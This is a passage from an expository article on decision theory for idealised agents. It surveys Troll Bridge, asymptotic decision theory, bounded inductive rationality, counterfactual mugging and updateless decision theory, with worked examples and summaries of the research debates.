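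The agent could also decide to stop thinking before it finds the proof. Demski replied that the agent would need a good rule for when to stop, which is itself an unsolved problem. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its probabilities are often unreliable.

The chicken rule therefore creates a dilemma. Agents need something like it to avoid spurious proofs in ordinary problems, but in Troll Bridge the rule itself leads to a new spurious proof. The same example also counts against attempts to generalise the rule. In its original mathematical form, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, acting yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, while refraining yields 5. Eisenstat meant it as a counterexample to the proposal that a consequence of an action is genuine if its proof from the action is much shorter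 than any proof of the opposite.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski mentions two ways to get the agent to cross the bridge. One is to loosen the agent's respect for proofs enough that the Löbian argument fails, although he would like a more principled reason for doing so in this case. The other is to use counterfactuals that logical implication does not determine. He argued in the *Troll Bridge* discussion that the agent could learn such counterfactuals from experience, for example by crossing many similar bridges safely. They would have to accurately predict the results of the actions the agent takes, but they could differ from what its logic implies about the actions it doesn't take.

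## Choosing by testing models and hypotheses against results

Conditioning gives an agent poor guidance about actions it rarely takes. One remedy is to give the agent models that return a payoff for every strategy, including the ones it never uses, and to let experience eliminate the wrong models. Asymptotic decision theory, from late 2016, takes this approach. A theory published in 2023 uses no such models and tests only whether following a piece of advice earns the rewards predicted for it.

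### Models that take a strategy as input

The agent in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* keeps a finite list of strategies, such as "always take one box", and a finite list of models called embedders. An embedder maps a strategy to a payoff between 0 and 1, possibly with some randomness, and has to specify every place where the strategy matters. In Newcomb's problem, one embedder might insert the strategy only where the agent chooses, while another also inserts it into the predictor's calculation.

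With a single embedder, the agent uses a logical inductor to estimate what the embedder would return for each strategy, then copies the strategy with the highest estimate. The inductor can learn these values even for strategies the agent never uses, because an embedder is a program, and what it returns for "always take both boxes" is a mathematical fact. Bets on an embedder's output are settled whatever the agent does, unlike the rich trader's bets in the five-and-ten problem.

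The harder task is to find the right embedder. In each round, the agent first tests the embedders with the reality filter. The agent gives each embedder its own program as the input strategy, and compares the payoff it expects the embedder to return with the payoff it expects to receive in reality. An embedder that is off by more than a small tolerance is rejected for that round, and the tolerance shrinks towards zero over time. From the embedders that pass, the agent picks the one that predicts the highest payoff for its best strategy, and copies that strategy. An embedder whose prediction was too high normally soon fails the filter, because the agent receives less than predicted.

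This can lead the agent to take one box against a predictor weaker than itself. In the write-up's version of the problem, the agent gets $1,000 for taking both boxes, plus $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability the predictor gives to its taking one. The correct embedder inserts the strategy into both parts of this payoff. It returns $1,000,000 for "always take one box" and $1,000 for "always take both", so an agent using this embedder copies the first strategy. Because the agent doesn't need to explore, it doesn't learn the misleading lesson that exploring agents learn in this problem.

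The result holds only if the agent learns to use the correct embedder. An embedder that leaves the prediction at its actual value also passes the filter, and once the agent habitually takes one box, this embedder estimates a payoff of $1,001,000 for taking both. If the agent then starts taking both, the prediction changes and the estimate falls. The two embedders' highest estimates are equal when the agent takes one box 99.9% of the time. If both embedders are on its list, the agent may end up taking one box about that often, which would cost it only about $1,000 a round.

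The write-up states about 90% confidence that the theory also handles Evidential Blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he foresees that the traveller will pay him afterwards.

### The cost of optimism

Choosing the embedder that predicts the highest payoff is sensible only if the agent eventually runs out of embedders that wrongly predict a high one. Suppose that for every number n, the list had an embedder in which pressing a button gives an electric shock the first n times and a payoff of 1 ever after. If the button always gives a shock, each press refutes one more embedder, but another always predicts a reward on the next press, so the agent would go on pressing forever. The list must therefore be finite, although one commenter suggested allowing an infinite list and penalising the more complicated embedders.

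The theory also treats each round as a separate choice. It offers no natural way to plan a sequence of actions in which the first affects what the later ones can achieve.

Its original version had much stricter conditions. Embedders had to vary continuously with the strategy, every strategy had to converge to fixed probabilities, and payoffs had to converge too. These conditions excluded most games one could define, even predicting a sequence of bits.

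### The evil problem and the search for fair ones

No decision theory can do best on every problem, since we can always imagine a tester who punishes its followers. Defenders of a theory therefore claim only that it does best on fair problems. The original paper on asymptotic decision theory called a problem fair if any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff.

The "evil" problem is fair by this definition, but seems rigged. A predictor works out which of two boxes an agent following some theory T would take, and puts $1,000 in the other. One of the boxes is shiny, and the agent values the shininess at $10. A deterministic agent following T knows that whichever box it takes will contain no money, so it takes the shiny one. Followers of other theories can work this out, take the plain box and get $1,000.

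An agent that learns by plugging strategies into the correct embedder does even worse. After each round it can compute what the other box contained. If it mostly took the shiny box, the plain one would look better, and vice versa, so it ends up taking each about half the time, in a pattern its own inductor can't predict. Always taking one particular box would then earn a little over $500 a round on average. The agent earns about $5, because it gets the shiny box about half the time and never gets the money. Its estimates are accurate in a sense, since the box it leaves behind does contain $1,000.

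The problem goes back to *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a forum post about timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. The post raises the possibility that the predictor is "rewarding irrationality", and notes that causal decision theorists make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem. It also asks which kind of problem agents are more likely to meet. Another problem in the post has ten boxes, and one reader generalised it to any theory T by putting the prize in the box that a simulated follower of T is least likely to take. A follower of T then has at most a 10% chance of winning, while any other agent with enough computing power can run the simulation and find the prize.

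The write-up tries a different definition of fairness. An embedder is regret-free if an agent that optimises for it expects to do at least as well in the long run as it would by optimising for any other embedder. The evil problem fails this test, because an agent with a false model that made it always take the plain box would earn about $500. If the predictor instead examines whichever agent is choosing, every agent gets either nothing or $10, and the problem is regret-free.

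This definition doesn't work in general either, because it still allows environments that penalize agents for using some other decision theory. One could define fairness separately for each agent, but then reasonable games might count as unfair to a simple agent.

### A flawed proof

The original paper included a theorem that an agent optimising for the correct embedder does at least as well in the long run as every strategy on its list. According to the write-up, the proof mistakenly infers that because two strategies have equal expected payoffs, a mixture of them behaves like either one.

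In one counterexample that isn't evil, an agent gets 1 for making the same move as its opponent and 0 otherwise, and the opponent always uses the same probabilities as the agent. "Always left" and "always right" both earn 1. The original choice rule splits its probability evenly between equally good strategies, so the agent and its opponent each pick a side at random. They match half the time, so the agent earns 0.5 on average.

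One of the theory's inventors defended the original version in the comments, on the grounds that the theorem concerned the limit as the agent's tolerance for error goes to zero. There may be no program that can compute the limiting agent's behaviour. If so, no embedder can contain a predictor that punishes the agent, and the evil problem cannot arise. The write-up's author agreed that the evil problem doesn't refute the original version. The inventor accepted that the proof was wrong but maintained that something like it might still work.

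### Two copies in a game of chicken

The theory's developers had set it aside because of an earlier objection that two asymptotic agents would crash into each other in chicken. Suppose each agent has an embedder in which the other driver studies whatever strategy the agent plugs in and responds to it. In this embedder, "always go straight" makes the other driver swerve. The embedder passes the reality filter because plugging in the agent's own program gives a correct description of the game. It also has the highest predicted payoff, so both agents use it and both go straight.

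The write-up's reply is that the agents would learn from crashing. Each crash would contradict the embedder's prediction that the other driver would swerve, so the embedder would eventually fail the filter. The theory's inventor answered that the filter doesn't check this prediction. It checks only what the embedder returns for the agent's own program, and the embedder correctly returns a crash. The false prediction is about a different input, the simple strategy of always going straight.

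The original continuity condition would exclude this embedder, because it requires an embedder to give nearly equal payoffs to two strategies that end up taking the same action. Both sides accepted this, so they disagreed only about whether the theory may use discontinuous embedders.

A natural repair is for the filter to check the strategy the agent ends up copying as well as the agent's own program. The critic who raised the objection suspected that this might turn the theory into something like conditioning on one's own action, and so lose its advantage against weak predictors. The write-up's author later proposed a filter that also compares payoffs conditional on each embedder the agent might plausibly pick, but this did not solve another example involving chicken.

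In that example, going straight gives a payoff of 1 if the other driver swerves and 0 in a crash, and swerving always gives 0.8. One embedder puts the agent's strategy in both cars, so the best strategy is to swerve 90% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81. The other puts the strategy only in the agent's own car, under which the best choice is to go straight whenever the other driver swerves more than 80% of the time. The agents seem to settle into using the first embedder 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Since the two drivers are the same program, they use the second embedder at the same time and crash. Their average payoff is therefore 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, although both embedders predict 0.81.

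This would refute the conjecture that, when all the embedders are regret-free, the theory does as well as each surviving embedder predicts. But the author couldn't establish that the second embedder is regret-free, so the write-up leaves the conjecture open. An agent that tests whole models can therefore still be wrong about strategies it doesn't use, even though the models give them definite values.

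### Advice that comes with a promise

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) leaves the payoffs of untaken options undefined. In each round, the agent sees a finite set of options, takes one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It aims only for the highest reward in the current round, even if its choice would lower its rewards for the next thousand rounds.

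The motivating example for the theory is a choice called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, takes the certain option, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option its program takes. If the program takes the certain option, the other option is worth 1, and if it takes the other option, that option is worth 0, so the rejected option is better in both cases. No omniscient agent can therefore consistently take the option it knows to be better.

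Under the new theory, the agent states an estimate of its reward each time it chooses. It also considers a class of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time limit. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round in which the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two conditions:

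- It does not overestimate. The average of its estimates minus its rewards over the first T rounds has a limit of at most zero as T grows.
- It covers every hypothesis in the class. Either it rejects the hypothesis in only finitely many rounds, or it has tested it and found it wanting. A test is a round in which the agent takes the recommended option, and the hypothesis's record is the sum of reward minus promise over all tests so far. If the agent keeps rejecting the hypothesis, its record in the rounds of rejection must go to minus infinity.

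One hypothesis recommends the certain option in the Simplified Adversarial Offer and promises a reward of 0.5. The reward always equals the promised amount, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0, and the agent may reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least 0.5. To avoid overestimating, the agent must also earn at least 0.5 on average. The other option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent has to take the certain option in almost every round.

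### A sequence of bets on pi

A sequence of bets on distant digits of pi shows how the two conditions work together. In round t, one option pays the binary digit of pi in position 2ᵗ, which is 0 or 1. The other pays a fixed amount, say 0.30 in odd rounds and 0.80 in even rounds. If the agent can't predict the digits any better than a coin toss, it should bet on the digit in odd rounds and take the fixed amount in even rounds, which earns 0.65 on average.

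The first condition alone does not require this. An agent could always bet on the digit and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, and its estimates would be right on average. Suppose there is also a hypothesis that recommends the fixed amount and promises exactly that amount. Following it always yields what it promises, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.30 in odd rounds and 0.80 in even rounds. The agent must therefore earn at least 0.55 on average, which it can do by always taking the fixed amount.

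The next hypothesis to add recommends betting on the digit and promises 0.49. Over 10,000 tests, it earns about 5,000 and has promised 4,900, so its record is about +100 and keeps rising, assuming that the choice of test rounds doesn't correlate with the digits. The agent can again reject the hypothesis only finitely often, so the agent's estimates in odd rounds must eventually be at least 0.49. With similar hypotheses promising 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, the agent's average reward has to reach 0.65. The agent can achieve this only by betting on the digit in odd rounds and not in even ones, with exceptions in an ever smaller fraction of rounds.

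If a hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.90 for betting on the digit, its record falls by about 0.40 per test. The record goes to minus infinity, so the agent may reject the hypothesis forever as long as it keeps testing it.

Oesterheld and colleagues explain why the promises are necessary. Without them, an agent could try out several rules and follow the one with the highest average reward, but this can favor a worse rule if the rules are tested on different options. Suppose the options are amounts of money, and the agent compares the rule "take the largest amount" with "take the smallest amount above 0.50, if there is one". If it tries the first rule on a choice between 0.20 and 0.40, and the second on a choice between 0.60 and 0.90, the first earns 0.40 and the second 0.60, so the worse rule looks better. Testing at random would remove this bias, but only if the environment could not predict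 the random choices. With promises, the agent compares each hypothesis's reward only with the reward it promised, so it doesn't matter that the first rule was tested on smaller amounts.

### An auction among hypotheses

Holding an auction among hypotheses in each round produces a BRIA. Every hypothesis has an account of virtual money and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The highest bidder pays its bid, and the agent follows that hypothesis's recommendation and adopts the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The reward the agent receives is then added to the winner's account.

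Suppose the hypothesis that promises 0.90 for the digit starts with 2.00. The first time it wins, it pays 0.90 and gets back 1 or 0, which leaves it with 2.10 or 1.10. It loses an average of 0.40 per win and soon can't afford its bids. The hypothesis that promises 0.49 gains an average of 0.01 per win. No balance can become negative, because a hypothesis never bids more than it has.

A good hypothesis may be unlucky in its first few tests, so every hypothesis also gets an allowance. Each hypothesis's allowance must add up to infinity over time, but the total per round across all hypotheses must go to zero on average. For example, hypothesis i can get an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n.

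The total allowance paid out also limits how far the agent can overestimate its rewards. Its estimates exceed its rewards only when hypotheses lose money, and hypotheses can't lose more than they have received. With this formula, allowances over the first 1,000 rounds total about 12.3, so the average overestimate is at most 0.0123. Over a million rounds it is at most 0.000024.

However, a hypothesis can wait a very long time to win its first auction. By round n, hypothesis number 10 has received about (ln n + 0.58)/100. If other hypotheses reliably bid 0.50, it cannot outbid them until about round 3 × 10²¹. A formula that gave hypotheses more money would shorten the wait but also fund more bad advice. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld describes this as the main trade-off in how fast such an agent learns.

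Each round of the auction takes little computation, unlike each day of the logical inductor algorithm. The agent only has to run the hypotheses that have received money so far and find the highest bid, without searching for suitable prices. If every hypothesis runs in quadratic time, the agent needs more than quadratic time only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. However, the agent can't run within the hypotheses' time limit. If it could, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis and could never test it, because testing it requires following its recommendation.

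Learning to act also risks greater losses than learning to predict, because an agent has to follow advice to test it. A logical inductor can test an unproven trader by giving it a few cents, which hardly affects the inductor's prices. Oesterheld compares this with checking someone's forecasts while ignoring them in one's own decisions. If the same person recommends more exercise, one can't find out whether the advice is good without exercising more. A BRIA therefore has to keep occasionally following even disastrous advice if the promised reward is high enough.

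For this reason its choices converge only in frequency. Suppose that in each round the agent names the highest price it would pay for a bet that pays a dollar if a fair coin lands heads. It will name about 50 cents in a fraction of rounds that approaches 100%, but it will also name every other possible price infinitely often. A logical inductor's price for the same bet would approach 50 cents. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor with some randomisation. They leave open whether stronger conditions could give BRIAs the kind of coherence logical inductors have.

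### Guaranteed rewards and lotteries

The argument about the Simplified Adversarial Offer generalises. Suppose that in every round t some option pays at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, and that some hypothesis in the class can identify that option and compute Lₜ. Then in the long run the agent's average reward is at least the average of the Lₜ. So someone who offers a BRIA a series of bad deals can't keep making money from it if it can always decline.

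A second theorem covers lotteries, including pseudorandom ones such as the digits of pi. Suppose an option has a mean payoff of μₜ in round t, and no rule within the agent's computational limits can select rounds in which the payoffs differ from these means on average. Then the agent earns at least the average of the means in the long run. The proof uses hypotheses that promise slightly less than μₜ, like the one that promised 0.49 above.

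The theorem on guaranteed rewards implies that a BRIA learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees every choice, because taking one box then always pays $1,000,000. But the guarantee has to hold in every round in which the agent takes the option, including tests. If the predictor foresees only the agent's habits, an agent in the habit of taking both boxes will find the opaque box empty when it tests taking one. The theorem then doesn't apply, because taking one box has no guaranteed reward. Asymptotic decision theory has an advantage here if it finds the correct embedder, because that embedder includes the effect of a change in habits.

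The most common alternative standard for learners of this kind is to minimise regret. Regret is how much less the learner earns in total than the best of a set of advisers would have earned with the contents of all the boxes held fixed. The standard requires regret per round to go to zero. If a predictor puts the money in whichever box it predicts the learner won't take, the learner can meet this standard only by randomising in a way the predictor can't foresee.

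Oesterheld gives Filan an example in which this standard leads the learner to choose badly. A predictor puts a million dollars in each of two boxes for every percentage point of probability that the learner takes the left box, then adds one dollar to the right box. Always taking the left box earns 100 million dollars, while always taking the right box earns one dollar. But a learner that takes the left box always has a dollar of regret, because the right box contains a dollar more, so minimising regret leads it to take the right box. The BRIA described above doesn't randomise, so a predictor that runs its program finds a probability of either 0% or 100%. Taking the left box therefore always pays 100 million dollars, and the agent learns to take it.

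### Two such agents in one game

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for two BRIAs that play the same game repeatedly, each choosing only for the current reward. For any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action, there are two BRIAs whose long-run frequencies of play come arbitrarily close to that pattern. Conversely, every BRIA that considers at least the simplest hypotheses earns no less in the long run than it could guarantee itself this way.

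The proof constructs the two agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Suppose both agents always estimate that they will earn 2.5. In 90% of rounds, they both cooperate and test nothing. The other 10% are test rounds, divided equally between the players and between the two actions. In a test round, one player takes the assigned action and tests every hypothesis that recommended it and promised more than 2.5, while the other player defects.

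A player tested this way gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The hypothesis "defect and get 5" therefore falls 4 short in each of its tests, and its record goes to minus infinity. Each agent averages at least 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than its estimate, so neither overestimates. Both agents meet the two conditions while cooperating at least 90% of the time, and rarer test rounds would bring this closer to 100%.

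By contrast, learners that minimise regret must end up defecting. The value-based learners studied by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues can't settle on a habit if another action has a higher expected reward given that habit. A BRIA can, because its conditions don't require it to test an action in the circumstances where it usually acts. In chicken with the earlier payoffs, for example, two BRIAs could both swerve almost all the time and get 6 each, although either could get 7 by going straight.

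Cooperation depends on when the tests happen. If an agent tested defection while the other was cooperating, it would get 5, and the hypothesis recommending defection would pass the test. The construction prevents this by choosing both players' test rounds jointly, so that each defects exactly when the other is testing. The theorem shows that mutual cooperation is compatible with this standard of rationality, but not that two BRIAs designed separately would reach it. It also allows a pattern in which one player regularly exploits the other and their average payoffs are 4 and 1.5.

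Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as cooperation in one-shot games and say it is unrelated to the folk theorems for repeated games, because their agents give no weight to future rewards. They are right about the agents' aims, but the agents do meet repeatedly, and each learns from a record in which the other responded to its attempts to defect. The defections in test rounds discourage defection much as punishment does in a repeated game, though neither agent intends them as a threat.

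### Plans and single choices

Extending the theory to plans is difficult. Oesterheld suggests to Filan that hypotheses could promise the total of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, and receive the money as the rewards come in. A hypothesis with a good plan would then have to allow for the chance that another hypothesis wins the auction partway through and spoils the plan.

Selling the right to a whole sequence of actions creates other problems. Suppose a plan pays 15 if a fair coin lands heads and 5 if it lands tails, so a sensible hypothesis bids up to 10 for it. If owners must sell to any higher bidder, another hypothesis can wait for the coin to land and buy the plan for just over 10 only if it lands heads. The first hypothesis then gets only about 7.50 on average, so it would lose money by bidding 10. But if owners may refuse to sell, a hypothesis that started rich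 can buy up long plans cheaply and keep better hypotheses out.

Even without plans, the theory doesn't determine what an agent should do in any particular round. Its conditions are about long-run averages and records, so they would still hold if one changed the agent's choices and estimates in only the first million rounds. Even in later rounds, the agent may be testing a bad hypothesis. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell an agent how best to use ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. If the binary digits of pi are unpredictable, a BRIA must eventually bet on them at even odds, but it may start with any odds.

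## Choosing a policy before learning a mathematical fact

An agent that bets sensibly on an unknown digit of pi may still not know how to act once it has computed the digit. This happens when the payment it would get if the digit had one value depends on what it would do if the digit had another. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009 with a coin toss. The "logical coin" version replaces the coin with a digit of pi.

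Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, picks a distant digit of pi that nobody has computed. If the digit is odd, Omega will ask the agent for 100 dollars. If it is even, Omega will give the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid the 100 dollars when asked. The digit turns out to be odd, and Omega asks for the money.

Before anyone computes the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950 dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent knows that the digit is odd, it refuses under CDT because paying has no good effects, and under EDT because agents who pay when the digit is odd end up 100 dollars poorer. Omega can foresee this, so such an agent also gets nothing when the digit is even.

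An ordinary bet has the same structure, since the loser pays for the sake of what it would have won if the bet had gone the other way. But a bettor usually also has a contract to honor or a reputation to protect, and the agent here has neither reason to pay.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), also from 2009, recommends paying. It tells the agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before the observation. *Updateless Decision Theory* presents the theory as a way to fix dynamic inconsistency, having conflicting desires at different times, like someone who sets an alarm at night and keeps snoozing it in the morning. An agent is inconsistent in this sense if it first wants to commit to paying but, once it learns the digit, wants to refuse.

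*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines two versions of the theory. Both use the agent's prior, the probabilities it had before observing anything.

- UDT 1.0 considers one observation at a time. On seeing o, the agent takes the action a with the highest expected utility, under the prior, conditional on "my policy assigns a to o".
- UDT 1.1 considers whole policies. The agent finds the policy π with the highest expected utility, under the prior, conditional on "my policy is π", and does what π says about o.

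UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for pressing one of each. If its prior gives probability r to its other choice being red, UDT 1.0 values red at 5r and green at 10(1 − r), so it recommends red when r is above 2/3. UDT 1.1 compares policies that cover both choices, so it recommends green both times.

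In the original mugging, both versions recommend paying if the prior gives the coin even odds. Demski and colleagues compare this to maximising total welfare across the agent's possible selves. The self who loses the toss gives up a little so that the self who wins can gain a lot.

### Which state of belief should judge the policy

With a coin toss, being updateless clearly means setting aside one observation, the result, while keeping all other knowledge and the full ability to reason. With a digit of pi, the agent has no such observation to set aside, because the digit follows from what it already knew. To recover its uncertainty, the agent has to go back to a state in which it had done less thinking, and that state lacks whatever else the thinking produced. Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) points out that thinking longer is a kind of updating, which UDT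 is supposed to avoid.

A logical inductor provides a series of earlier states, one for each day. Suppose that on some day the price of "the digit is even" is q. If Omega's offer is taken at face value, a policy of paying is worth 10,000q − 100(1 − q) = 10,100q − 100 dollars, which is positive if q is above 1/101, or about 1%. On late days the inductor has learned the digit, so q is close to 0 and the policy is worth about −100 dollars. On very early days q can be anything. If it happened to be 0.001, the agent would refuse to pay despite having no evidence about the digit. Early prices may be just as wrong about Omega, for instance by implying that Omega fines everyone who pays.

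The agent therefore needs to choose its policy at a stage when it can understand the offer but doesn't yet know the digit. Ideally, its beliefs at that stage would allow for everything it might later compute, as a good prior over coin tosses allows for every sequence of results. None of the theorems about logical inductors guarantees such beliefs.

### Imagining a different digit

Another problem with the logical version is that when the digit is even, Omega has to predict how the agent would act if told it was odd. With a coin, Omega can simulate the agent and show the simulation the other side. But an agent that can compute digits of pi may check the claim and find it false.

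If Omega leaves the simulated agent's arithmetic alone, the agent can do better than UDT recommends. It can compute the digit and follow the rule "if asked, pay only if I calculate that the digit is even". When the digit is odd, the agent refuses and loses nothing. When the digit is even, the simulated agent calculates that it is even and pays when asked, so the real agent collects 10,000 dollars. Before the digit is known, this rule has an expected value of 5,000 dollars, compared with 4,950 for always paying.

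Omega could instead make the simulated calculation come out odd, but then it is unclear what else it has to change. A logical inductor's traders may compute the same digit by many methods, some of them well hidden, and making a falsehood about pi consistent would mean changing much of mathematics. Omega could treat two agents differently even though they behave identically in every real situation, because it found and altered the calculation in one and missed it in the other. For this reason, some regard the logical mugging as an unfair test. They see being updateless about mathematics as a way to influence a predictor's calculations rather than as concern for impossible worlds.

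But the problem can be stated without false arithmetic. Suppose at first nobody, including Omega, can compute the digit. Omega sets r to its probability that the agent will pay if the digit is odd. Later, everyone can compute the digit. If it is even, Omega pays $10,000 with probability r. If it is odd, the agent chooses whether to pay $100. Omega never has to imagine pi having a different digit, and beforehand it is still best to be an agent that will pay. So we still have to decide which state to use when judging the policy.

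### Selecting a policy partway through

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes dividing the decision between an early and a late state of the same inductor. To act on day n, the agent first runs the inductor only to a much earlier day f(n), such as the logarithm of n. With logarithms to base 2, an agent acting on day 1,000,000 would use the prices of about day 20. It uses these prices to choose a policy, which here is a program that takes all the prices of day n as its input and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor to day n and applies the policy:

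policy = the program π with the highest E_f(n)(U | policy = π)

action = policy(Pₙ)

One available program pays Omega regardless of the later prices for the digit. Another takes the action that looks best according to those prices, so it refuses. If the digit is still unpredictable on day f(n), the first program has the higher expected value, so the agent chooses it and pays. The agent can still use the later prices for everything else.

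The scheme needs some changes to work. Sentences that mention day n may be too long for the inductor to have priced by day f(n), so the early state's estimates refer instead to an unspecified day x with f(x) = f(n). Demski also assumes an inductor that withstands exponential-time traders, which assigns good probabilities to longer sentences. The agent occasionally picks a policy at random so that bets about unused policies are settled. The list of policies also has to grow slowly, or the agent might keep choosing policies whose value the inductor has overestimated.

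Policy selection also handles several problems that defeated earlier rules. In "agent simulates predictor", the early state contains less information than the predictor has if f grows slowly enough. The predictor can then foresee which policy the agent will select, and the agent selects a one-boxing policy. If the predictor fills the box whenever it expects one-boxing with at least 95% probability, the agent can take both boxes just under 5% of the time and average almost $1,000,050. In Evidential Blackmail, the agent uses the early state to compare policies before any letter arrives. Paying does not change the chance of a scandal, so the agent selects a policy of refusing to pay.

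In another problem, there may be no state early enough to choose the right policy from. A creator examines an agent's program and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but prefers doing so to never existing. Once it knows it exists, it sees no reason to plant them. Policy selection changes this only if the policy is chosen from an early state in which the agent's existence is not yet known. But it would be natural to supply facts about the agent, or its sense data, as axioms from the start, and then its existence is known even in the earliest state.

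The proposal fails in a different way on Troll Bridge. According to Demski's sketch, making f grow more slowly only delays the day when the early state finds the Löbian proof and the agent stops crossing.

### The choice of the early day

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick", mainly because it gives no guidance on how to choose f. If f grows more slowly, the agent pays in muggings whose digits are easier to compute, but the agent also takes longer to settle on sensible policies. In the comments on the post, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very start and immediately decide to ignore the digit. Demski answered that an inductor's first beliefs are too poor for it to recognise a mugging.

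Richard Ngo suggested adding a layer, so that an even earlier state, on day f(f(n)), chooses how the state of day f(n) should choose. Martín Soto replied that each extra layer protects better against learning too much, but gives more control to a state with too little information. He argued that no general solution exists, because an agent cannot tell which facts it would be better off not using until it has thought about them. His argument seems right for a single rule that has to work in every environment. Other rules could still work well in the environments an agent is likely to meet, and Soto thinks the effort should go into those.

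Which information the agent should ignore also depends on how Omega makes its prediction. Demski and colleagues show this with a mugging that uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Omega takes 10 dollars on heads and may pay 100 on tails, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega predicts only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should use those tosses to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if that chance is below 10/11. If they suggest a 95% chance of heads, paying has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 10 = −4.50 dollars, so the agent should refuse.

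Now suppose that Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the sets of practice tosses it might have seen. If a given set has probability p, a policy of paying after seeing it adds 50p dollars in expectation and costs at most 10p dollars. The agent should therefore pay regardless of what the practice tosses suggest. UDT 1.1 gives the right answer in both versions, because it recommends that the agent use information whenever Omega conditions its prediction on that information.

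Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat its own calculations in the same way. It would use most of what it computes and ignore a result only if it had reason to think that other possible branches depended on it ignoring that result. This would limit the damage from a bad early state. But they don't have a full account of what should count as an observation when an agent learns by thinking.

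### The same coin every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) tests how long an agent should keep ignoring what it knows. Omega comes back every week and asks for another 100 dollars, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent 10,000 dollars in every week for which it predicted the agent would pay. After 100 weeks, an agent that keeps paying has lost 10,000 dollars and knows it will never get anything back.

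An agent that follows UDT with even odds and values every dollar equally must pay forever. Before the toss, a policy of paying for k weeks and then stopping is worth $4,950 × k, ignoring any discount for delay, so each week of refusing loses another $4,950. The agent learns nothing about the coin after the first week, since it knew the result from the start. An agent that pays at first and refuses later must therefore value money differently as the amounts grow, or stop judging its policy by the original odds. Otherwise it is dynamically inconsistent, and would have bound itself in advance to keep paying if it could.

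The first possibility can justify stopping. Suppose Omega comes five times, and the agent starts with 500 dollars and wants to maximise the product of its final wealth in the two branches, as in one kind of bargain between them.

| Times it pays | Wealth if the coin favours it | Wealth if it does not | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
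| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

This agent pays twice. An agent that maximised its average wealth across the two branches would pay all five times.

Demski's main argument is that a real agent has to learn that the coin is fair and Omega honest, which the description of a mugging takes as given. The agent would most plausibly learn this from a long record of similar tosses and offers. The case for paying is most convincing when the agent sees its choice as one of a series. With a new toss each week, an agent willing to pay wins about half the tosses over 100 weeks and gains roughly 495,000 dollars. If a single toss is reused every week, the losses never average out. Demski suggests that calling a toss fair means it fits naturally into a sequence with about half heads and no pattern the agent can exploit. Similarly, he finds a mugging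 on a very distant digit of pi more persuasive than one on an early digit.

Several readers would keep paying. One compared the weekly visits to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and another asked what repetition adds beyond higher stakes, given that the agent learns nothing new. These replies hold if the agent is justified in using its original odds, which is the point in dispute. A third reader would pay when the outcome depended on a coin but never when it depended on a digit of pi, because a world with a different digit would conflict with everything else one knows. Demski conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share his intuition.

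Demski came to prefer an example in which an agent's prior gives a 50% chance to a world of lizards who richly reward agents for not being updateless. If the agent follows UDT and the reward is large enough, it will refuse muggings on Earth, even after seeing that it is on Earth and there are no lizards. Agents need broad priors in order to learn, and a broad prior contains many such worlds. One reader objected that an ordinary Bayesian can also obey an imaginary god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski replied that an ordinary Bayesian has ways to limit this problem that do not help an updateless agent. Another reader suggested that worlds with opposite demands might cancel out. Demski granted that he had overstated the danger, but he doubted that everything would cancel.

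### Allowing the prior to change

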